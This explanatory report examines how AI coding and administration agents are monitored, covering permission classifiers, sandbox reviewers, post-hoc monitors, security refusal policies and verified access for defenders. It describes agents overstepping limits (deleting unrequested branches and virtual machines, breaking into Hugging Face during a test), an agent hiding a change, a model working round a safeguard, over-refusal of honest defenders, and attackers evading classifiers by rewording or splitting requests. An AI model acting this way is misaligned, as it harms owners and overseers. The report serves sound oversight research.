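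The classifier is less reliable when the agent deletes one wrong branch than when it deletes a whole batch. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) gave Claude Code 32 versions of a branch clean-up task. The agent attempted 22 deletions that went beyond the request, and auto mode allowed 17 of them. It seldom stopped commands that targeted a single colleague's branch but often objected to those that deleted several at once. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacted to the size of the operation instead of checking whether the user had authorised each target. This is a guess based on only five correct blocks, but it would explain why auto mode stopped the deletion in Anthropic's example and missed most of the ones in this test.

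### The results of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. A block by the filter alone multiplies the odds that an action is overeager by about 11, and a block by both stages multiplies them by about 200. Most blocks could still be mistaken if overeager actions are rare enough. Approval became weaker evidence that an action is not overeager, because passing the filter alone divides the odds by about 14, while passing the full system divides them by only about 6.

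The 17% figure comes from about 9 misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). That range assumes a random sample, but Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

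In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

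The false positive rate of 0.4% applies to each call, and a session can contain hundreds of calls. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its session transcripts included a denial. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial, so Gusto's figure doesn't show whether the classifier stopped many bad actions or hardly any. One Gusto engineer did say that the denials he had seen made sense.

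### When the request is ambiguous

Ji and colleagues designed their test to be difficult. Its 128 prompts asked for four kinds of administrative work: deleting branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each prompt had an answer key listing what the user had authorised, and the forbidden targets had names similar to the permitted ones. For example, the user's job and a colleague's job might have almost the same number.

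Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because many of them were edits to files inside the project, which it doesn't review. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). These rates are about the same, so a block in this test was no evidence that an action was unauthorised.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, because the answer key and Anthropic's rules differ on what a vague request permits. One prompt said that a stale job "could use attention". The answer key allows the agent to cancel that job, but under Anthropic's rules such a remark might not be an instruction, so the classifier could be marked wrong for following those rules. The agent also often retried a blocked restart, and each new block counted as a separate false alarm, which inflated the total.

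This explanation doesn't account for the misses, however, because the unauthorised actions were wrong under both standards, and the classifier let 64 of 91 through. It also blocked more actions when the task concerned live systems, but the increase was larger for authorised actions than for unauthorised ones. Between low-risk and high-risk targets, the share of authorised actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9% to 35%, while the share of unauthorised actions it blocked rose from 12% to 25%.

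Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. They also tested the April version of the system, which ran on an older model and predated Anthropic's announcement that the classifier could check the state of a repository. Still, vague requests to tidy up a shared system are a normal part of an administrator's work.

### Compared with people

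Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default required only that it be more accurate than the people it replaced, who were approving 97% of permission prompts by August.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

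Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed. If they had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, the combined detection rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who has been clicking through prompts for hours adds little protection as a second reviewer.

The low refusal rate also changes the earlier calculation of whether to ask, block or pass. Asking was the cheapest option, at $11, assuming people refused 90% of hostile actions. If they refuse only 13.6%, asking costs about $87, which is more than blocking ($50) and only slightly less than letting the action pass ($100).

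But the testers were working on a practice project that they had no reason to care about, and engineers may read more carefully when their own database is at stake. The dangerous commands were also so plain that the testers mostly just had to spot the danger, and Anthropic's own analysis found that missing the danger seldom caused auto mode's failures. The study doesn't show how people and auto mode would compare on a force-push that the user might or might not have meant to allow, where the user has the advantage of knowing what they meant.

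People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the prompts. This suggests that a few substantial questions would get better answers than hundreds of small ones, though users may just disagree with plans more often than with single commands. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

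Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that caused harm rated as damage to a live system or worse, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

However, users may have chosen their mode according to the risk. Vorwerck quotes a cloud engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The percentage of flagged auto mode sessions with serious harm would also fall if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, even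 if the number of serious incidents stayed the same.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, partly by giving it the facts about repositories mentioned above. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

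Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts. The test could therefore hardly measure what auto mode added. It also used one fixed set of attacks, optimised against an older Claude model, and an attacker who can adapt to the current system may do better.

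### Harm that the command does not show

Language models are quite good at recognising a dangerous command from its text. aegish, a prototype Linux shell, sends each command a person types to a language model, which allows it, blocks it, or shows a warning and asks for confirmation. Its developers tested nine models on 676 harmful commands and 496 harmless ones. Every model accepted at least 96.8% of the harmless commands, and four blocked more than 95% of the harmful ones. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, blocked 97.8%. Larger models sometimes did worse. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked 92.0%, partly because its safety filters returned empty answers to some commands, which counted as misses.

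The aegish test avoided most dual-use actions. The harmful commands came from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and the developers removed any command from the harmless set that their own rules required them to block. A warning also counted as a correct answer for a harmless command. The high scores show that the models can recognise well-known attack techniques, which is a different skill from working out whether someone had permission.

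Sometimes the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. Programmers often type `make clean && make` to delete the files left over from an earlier build and start again, but a file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of two projects where this command has different effects. In one it deletes only the leftover files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history. A monitor that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart.

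The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to keep the changes. It takes a snapshot, disconnects the network, runs the command and writes a short report of the files changed, the passwords or keys read and the connections attempted. A language model then compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

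Wu and colleagues tested Caper by using it in place of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a protected file, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode's own classifier and in 6.9% with Caper. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions, compared with 3.9% for the original classifier. On a different benchmark of 682 tasks, where the harm was usually easier to foresee, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%.

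In these tests, auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures are evidence about Anthropic's design, not the service its customers use. Caper used the same model, so the comparison between the two designs is fair.

In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command because data was disappearing without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the migration that the user needed.

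Observing a command's effects helped mainly by preventing false alarms. When Wu and colleagues had the model predict the effects from the command's text and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with observation. But the model then blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts because it couldn't confirm that they were harmless, compared with 1.0% when it was given the observed effects.

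The benchmark is weak evidence of how well monitors judge authorisation. A model given the command and its effects, but not the user's request, left harm in only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocked none of the matching harmless ones. This worked because destroying a source file was always wrong in these tasks, whereas in real administration a user sometimes wants the file deleted.

Caper also can't test everything an administrator does in advance. A snapshot can restore a folder, but not a virtual machine deleted from a cloud account or an e-mail already sent. Wu and colleagues deal with this by keeping the test copy off the network, so a command that needs a live service fails before its effects can be observed.

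### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the network. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may do something outside those limits. According to OpenAI's guide, *Auto-review*, the feature changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox as it was.

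The reviewer considers the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects, and it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

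In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's auto mode refused 83%, but its test used real actions, which may have been harder to judge than OpenAI's invented ones. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This measures agreement with users, who approve nearly everything, so some of those requests may have deserved a refusal.

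Auto-review relies on the sandbox to make the actions it doesn't review safe, so an agent can delete the wrong files within its permitted folder without asking for approval. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks would have happened inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that is hiding its aims, since such a model could make a request that looks harmless.

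### Reading the whole record afterwards

OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents differently. Its monitor reads the entire conversation afterwards, including the tool results and the chain of thought that Anthropic keeps from its classifier. OpenAI says the monitor covers more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

With the full record, the monitor can check where the agent found a name, what it believed about a file and why it chose one command over another. But the agent's account may be misleading, and the tool results may contain planted instructions. A thirty-minute delay is short for an investigation but far too long to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

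IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own. This is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and the monitor might miss the same subtle actions they do. OpenAI has not published a miss rate for ordinary sessions, and measuring one would be hard without people reading a large random sample.

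When a company uses its most capable model to watch agents built on the same model, the monitor may share the agents' flaws. OpenAI has said that it runs older models as additional monitors. This helps if the older models fail in different ways, but they may understand less of what a newer agent is doing.

Monitors may also need to look beyond single actions when sessions are long. OpenAI described a case in July 2026 in which each of a model's steps could look acceptable, although the model stated openly in its reasoning that it was working round a safeguard. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows a session in real time and can pause it so that the user can decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was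 a command to kill every process that the agent had permission to kill on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

OpenAI's security team also uses these records to interpret ordinary security alerts. An alert might show only that Codex did something unusual on an employee's laptop. According to OpenAI, an AI system then reads the original request, the agent's actions, the approvals and the results, and helps the team decide whether the agent behaved as expected, made an innocent mistake or caused a real incident, so the team doesn't have to guess the intent from the command.

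### The case for fixed limits

The programmer Simon Willison doubts that any AI monitor should be the main defence. A language model may allow an action once and block it the next time, so good test results don't guarantee how it will behave later. In March he wrote that he would rather run agents in a sandbox with fixed limits on file and network access. He also criticised auto mode's exception for packages that a project already lists, because someone may have tampered with them. On the day he wrote, this had just happened to LiteLLM, a widely used programming library.

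By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every command. He pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wanted more independent evidence about prompt injection. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

The case for fixed limits is strongest when the agent doesn't need the access they block. A coding agent fixing a spelling mistake doesn't need the customer database, and a rule that keeps it out works every time, whatever the agent intends. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks that need the network break the isolation. This is a bigger problem in system administration than in programming, because administrators mostly work on live systems.

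Even so, a company can often narrow the access for a particular task. A login that worked only for the three virtual machines the user had named would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deleting three others, without any judgement about intent. But someone would have had to create that login before the task began, already knowing exactly which machines the user meant.

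## What can a monitor do when it cannot verify the requester's purpose?

Limiting an agent to the machines its user names doesn't help if the user is an attacker who names someone else's machines. Auto mode has a similar weakness, because it treats the user's messages as the source of permission. AI companies face this problem whenever a stranger asks for help with computer security. They train their models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers that can block a request before the model answers it. The models and classifiers both have to judge the stranger's purpose mostly from what the stranger types.

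### Two opposite mistakes

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms, convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing, and broke into a handful of their targets.

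In July 2026 Hugging Face had the opposite problem. Its security team had detected an intruder and wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards, Hugging Face wrote, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face named none.

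The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. They used it to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of days.

If a provider simply made its safeguards stricter, mistakes like the first one would become rarer and mistakes like the second more common, and loosening them would do the reverse.

Hugging Face recovered quickly because it had the staff and computers to run a large model, both of which a smaller company might have lacked. It advised defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, which could have removed this fallback.

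Willison (2026) is more critical of the safeguards in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. He thinks they may be making people less safe, because Chinese open-weight models seem to lack them and users could probably remove any that exist. He is right that a refusal does little to stop an attacker who has a good free substitute. But the spies in 2025 made the effort to deceive Claude, presumably because they expected it to be more useful than a model with no safeguards.

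The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI calls their actions "unintended". No person had a malicious purpose, so a monitor that correctly inferred what OpenAI's staff wanted would have found nothing wrong.

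Knowing the purpose may even have made the staff less cautious. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted them to suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. They traced it to the same kind of test and advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now says some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

A check on authorisation would have been more useful, because permission to run a test doesn't include permission to enter another company's servers. After the incident, OpenAI ran its Auto-review system on records of the models' behaviour and found, in preliminary experiments, that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI had an interest in a favourable result, but the finding is plausible because the models had gone far beyond their task.

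### Does it help to say that you are authorised?

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that explaining the situation seemed to make a model more likely to refuse an honest defender. They studied 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professionals playing the intruders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%.

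| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| A word associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A sign of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A sign of authorisation, when the request also has an attack word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The 50% figure is uncertain because the percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both an attack word and a sign of authorisation. The comparison in the second row uses more than a hundred requests with a sign of authorisation, but students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive.

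To test that explanation, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite requests without the signs of authorisation. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the wording itself mattered. However, the rewriting did not always fully remove the signs. In the one example they give, "a cybersecurity competition try-out" became "a cybersecurity challenge", which conveys nearly the same excuse, yet Llama refused the first version and answered the second. Some of the drop may therefore have come from incidental changes in wording, or from asking again.

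The method of counting refusals also matters. A program searched each response for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a virus might contain both. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. Such overcounting could partly explain why the reported refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. Hugging Face's experience shows that models can refuse log analysis too, at least when the log is full of attack commands.

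All three models date from 2024, and newer ones, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, may believe claims of authorisation too readily. The study also included no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether the models' suspicion of such claims helps stop attacks.

Some suspicion of claimed authorisation would be reasonable. If 60% of honest defenders mention their authorisation and only 10% of attackers do, the claim divides the odds of hostility by 6, and a model should be more willing to help. But attackers will notice that the claim works. If 90% of them start making it, the claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, and honest people do better by leaving it out.

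*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring the stated purpose. One example is a request to search cloud storage for files with names containing words such as "password", download them and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the actions were identical.

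They propose judging a request by five properties of its content:

- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much technical expertise the model would supply
- how much the answer could help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A model that looks for flaws in a private program contributes little to an attack. It contributes much more if it writes code that exploits those flaws, and it does nearly all the work if it also finds targets and runs the code. The cloud storage request rates poorly on most of these properties, since defenders rarely need to collect passwords and erase the logs. Hugging Face's request would probably have rated well, because reconstructing an intrusion is very useful to the victim and carries out no part of a new attack.

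Linder and colleagues rightly give little weight to a claim of good intentions, since an attacker has every reason to pose as a tester. But they go too far in ignoring admissions of bad intentions, because an honest tester has little reason to announce a theft. Their framework also assesses one request at a time, although they acknowledge that an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each contribute little, as the operators did in 2025.

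### One policy for everyone who might ask

If a model can't tell which of many people is sending a request, it has to treat them all alike. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, suggests considering everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best across that group. The model then doesn't have to decide whether this particular person is lying.

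Suppose that 1,000 people send a request and a share h of them are hostile. Helping an honest person is worth b, and helping a hostile one adds harm H. By the same reasoning as for the blocking threshold, helping everyone is better than refusing everyone when:

h < b / (b + H)

The table gives invented figures for two requests. In the mild one, someone asks what a suspicious command in a log does. In the severe one, someone asks an agent to break into a power company's live control network, supposedly as an authorised test.

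| | Explain a suspicious command | Break into a power company's network |
|---|---|---|
| Honest senders | 980 | 999 |
| Hostile senders | 20 | 1 |
| Value of helping each honest sender | $50 | $5,000 |
| Added harm from helping each hostile sender | $200 | $50,000,000 |
| Total value of helping | $49,000 | about $5,000,000 |
| Total harm from helping | $4,000 | $50,000,000 |
| Better policy | Help everyone | Refuse everyone |

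Hostile senders are 20 times as common for the mild request as for the severe one, but the model should still answer the mild request unless at least a fifth of its senders are hostile. For the severe request, the threshold is about 1 hostile sender in 10,000, so the model should refuse it even though 99.9% of the people making it are honest.

The constitution's examples lead to similar conclusions. It says Claude should not give real help with making biological weapons, even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research. It also says Claude should not refuse a reasonable request because of "possible but highly unlikely harms", or assume bad intent unnecessarily.

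The group of people likely to be making a request depends on where the model is working. A company that builds a product on Claude can give it standing instructions, and Claude's constitution describes how these should affect its response to a user who asks for medical information. Claude should be more willing to answer if the instructions say it is assisting intensive-care teams, and more cautious if they say to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public. Similarly, a monitor inside a company's IT department can assume that most requests come from the company's administrators, but a public chatbot can't.

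The results depend heavily on H, which should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If nine out of ten hostile senders could do the same damage with an open-weight model, the expected harm from helping with the severe request falls from $50 million to $5 million, roughly equal to the benefit. This is the strongest version of Willison's complaint. It applies best to ordinary malware analysis, which GLM-5.2 could evidently do, and least to tasks that only the most capable models can do.

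The hostile share, h, may also change in response to the policy. If a model becomes known for answering a certain kind of request, more attackers will send it, so a provider has to keep re-estimating h.

The policy also has to hold when the same request is reworded. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 versions has about an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. The inconsistency that Linder and colleagues found is therefore worse than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying introductions until one works, while a defender in the middle of an incident has less time to experiment.

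Besides helping or refusing, a model could explain how the power company's network might be vulnerable but decline to touch it, or offer to test a copy. The constitution asks Claude to consider such alternatives. It also asks Claude not to present a weakened answer as complete. Doing so could be dangerous for a responder who believed that the analysis of an intrusion was finished.

A single policy is still unfair to the 999 honest testers, who lose a useful service because of one dishonest requester. They need evidence of their purpose that is harder to fake than a sentence in the request.

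### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their safeguards for security professionals they have vetted. OpenAI sets out the terms of its programme, Daybreak, on a help page. The current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* date from October 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis and incident response | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
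| Authorised attacks to test security | Daybreak Red, for organisations only | Red Team Access, for organisations only and up to 75 users |
| More restricted access | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model | Specialized Access for testing critical systems, up to 25 users |
| What individuals need | A paid plan, proof of identity and age (18 or over), a hardware security key | A paid plan and a government photo ID |
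| Work for customers | Not covered | Needs separate approval |

Verification divides the senders in the earlier calculation into two groups, and the provider can set a different policy for each. Suppose only 1 in 100,000 verified testers is hostile. For every 1,000 severe requests from this group, the expected harm is $500,000 and the benefit is still about $5 million, so the provider should help. In practice, Anthropic is more careful than this. It reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, and it prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

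Hugging Face's work would fall within Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but a company has to join before it needs the help. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. The intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, so an application made at the first alarm might have been approved only after the damage was done. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after discovering that OpenAI's own models were responsible for the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026).

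Both companies warn that their models may still refuse requests from approved users. OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off until an administrator or user turns them on, and Daybreak Blue doesn't relax them at all for GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, so they have to do sensitive work on a less capable model.

Other people can't join at all, because Anthropic excludes users of its free plan and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must, among other conditions, have registered as a business at least a year ago and have two certified testers. In an earlier version of its October terms, Anthropic said it also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that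 mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Some of those customers do legitimate defensive work, but Anthropic has less control over what else they might use the models for.

Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and suggests providing stronger evidence.

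Models may also become less helpful to unverified people. Suppose that 900 of the 999 honest testers in the example join a verification programme. The one hostile sender is then among 100 unverified people instead of 1,000, so the hostile share rises from 0.1% to 1%. A provider that follows the formula should then refuse some requests it used to accept. This would mostly affect students and volunteers, who are least likely to have the right documents.

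Verification is better evidence of who someone is than of what they want. Nathan Van Buren's login was valid, and the criminals behind TrustConnect passed a certificate issuer's checks. An approved analyst can turn dishonest, and an intruder can steal an approved account. The rules on hardware keys and passwords make such theft harder. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login even for Defense Access and will no longer allow long-lived keys, which work for anyone who copies them.

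Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI says it found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

One of Anthropic's conditions addresses authorisation more directly by requiring an organisation's in-house testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the right question to ask, but the organisation answers it when applying, and Anthropic doesn't say that it checks the approval for each later test.

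### Reviewing the whole account

A provider can also look at what an account does over time. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic found that each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the operators. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also moved from looking for weaknesses to taking private data and sorting it by its value to an intelligence service. A company that hires testers wants to know whether they can reach its data, but it has no obvious use for having the data sorted that way.

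Activity alone can be misleading, because Hugging Face's responders also had to submit thousands of attack commands within a short time. The responders wanted models to read a record of commands that somebody else had already run, while the spies had Claude run new ones against other people's computers. A monitor that sees an agent's tool calls can check for this difference, but a classifier that reacts to the text of an attack command can't, because the text is the same in both cases.

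When an agent is acting on somebody else's computers, the provider can also ask the owner whether they authorised the work. Operators who falsely claim to be testing a bank can't easily get the bank to confirm it. Anthropic contacted affected organisations during its investigation, after it had detected the campaign. Asking them beforehand would have settled whether the operators had permission, but checking with owners first would be too slow for routine work and would tell an outsider what a customer was doing. It makes most sense for the few requests that could do severe harm.

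Account review usually comes too late to prevent the first harm. Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded. Attackers can also spread their work across several accounts or providers, so that each provider sees only its own part.

For this review, the provider must also keep records of what its customers do. Anthropic makes this a condition of its programme, with exceptions for some organisations, and is preparing a way for eligible organisations to store the data in cloud systems they control. An incident responder's records may include stolen passwords and details of the victim's security weaknesses. Hugging Face saw it as an advantage of GLM-5.2 that none of this data left Hugging Face's own computers.

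## Which software-labelling rules work for AI agents?

For decades, antivirus companies had to judge programs without knowing who would run them or why. They relied on rules about notice, consent, hiding and removal, and those rules are worth trying on agents. Sophos has already applied one of the old labels to OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant with access to its user's files, e-mail and accounts. McKerchar, Sophos's security chief, writes in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that the company now detects OpenClaw as a potentially unwanted application, and warns that anyone who can send such an agent a message effectively gets the agent's permissions.

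The label helps a company keep OpenClaw off its computers, but a company that has decided to use agents has to judge their actions instead. An analyst can spend eight hours on a program with a million copies, and the analysis applies to every copy. An agent's action happens once, and a monitor may have only seconds to judge it. The slow, careful work therefore has to go into rules that the monitor can reuse.

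### What each rule becomes

| Rule | Question about a program | Question about an agent's action | Does the rule carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Does the user learn what it does? | Did the agent present a plan and report its changes? | With changes |
| Consent | Did the user agree to install it? | Did someone entitled to do so permit this action on this target? | With large changes |
| Visibility | Can the user see it running? | Can the owner see what the agent did? | Yes |
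| Ease of reversal | Can the user uninstall it? | Can anyone undo the effects? | With changes |
| Distribution | How did this copy arrive? | Where did the instruction come from? | With changes |
| Reputation | What do other vendors and users think of it? | How has this agent behaved before? | Mostly fails |
| Tampering | Does it switch off security software? | Does it weaken security tools, logs or its own monitor? | Yes |
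| Published criteria | Can the publisher read the rules? | Can the user and employer read and change the rules? | Yes |
| User override | Can the user keep the program? | Can someone allow this one action? | If it is narrow |
| Appeal | Can the publisher get the label removed? | Can anyone reverse the block in time? | Mostly fails |

An installer gives notice once, but if an agent gave notice before every command, people would approve the prompts without reading them. The agent would do better to present a plan before it starts and list its changes when it finishes. In Lim and Neo's test, an agent removed a deliberate protection from a file and never mentioned it. Under a notice rule, failing to mention the change would count against the agent even if no rule protected the file.

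Vendors looked for consent when a program was installed, usually from the person at the keyboard. Letting an agent run doesn't permit everything it might do, so EnigmaSoft's principle that consent to one risky behaviour doesn't cover another matters even more for agents. It is also less clear whose consent counts, because an instruction may come from a user, an employer or another agent. OpenAI (2026) explains that administrators can enforce settings in Codex that users can't override. This suggests a workable order of authority in which the employer sets the limits, the user can permit actions within them, and an agent can pass on only the permission it received.

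The visibility rule was awkward for offices, where IT departments sometimes hide support software from staff. It works better for agents if "visible" means visible to the computer's owner. An agent has little reason to hide its work from the people it works for, so concealment is strong evidence that something is wrong.

Uninstalling a program usually removes most of it, but some of an AI agent's actions, such as sending an e-mail, can't be undone. Reversibility is still a good measure of how severe an action is. On the 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic used to grade harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

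McAfee's rules on distribution penalised programs that arrived through spam or malware. The equivalent for an agent is the source of its instruction, since a user's request carries more authority than a sentence on a web page. The original rule still applies to anything the agent installs. VirusTotal (2026) examined skills, add-on instructions that teach an agent new tasks. One, called "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Skills of this kind told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source during set-up. An agent might follow such an instruction without hesitating.

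Reputation doesn't work for AI agents because it depends on the thing being judged staying the same from one use to the next. Microsoft attaches reputation to files and to the certificates that publishers sign them with, so one good or bad file can affect a publisher's other programs. An agent's model stays the same between tasks, but the request, the target and the permission change. A good record supports a lower estimate of how often an agent acts harmfully, but it is weak evidence about any particular action. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on other clean-ups could not have shown whether it was about to delete the right virtual machines. Microsoft's treatment of unknown software is a better precedent, because it shows a warning that the user can dismiss. A monitor can similarly ask about an action it doesn't recognise.

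The rule against tampering carries over to AI agents most easily, because few tasks require an agent to weaken security. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block an agent from disabling logging, changing its own permission settings, or adding login keys or scheduled jobs that would let someone back in later. McAfee accepted tampering if the user gave informed consent, but the rule against tampering with an agent's own monitor needs to be stricter, with no exception that the agent or its user can invoke.

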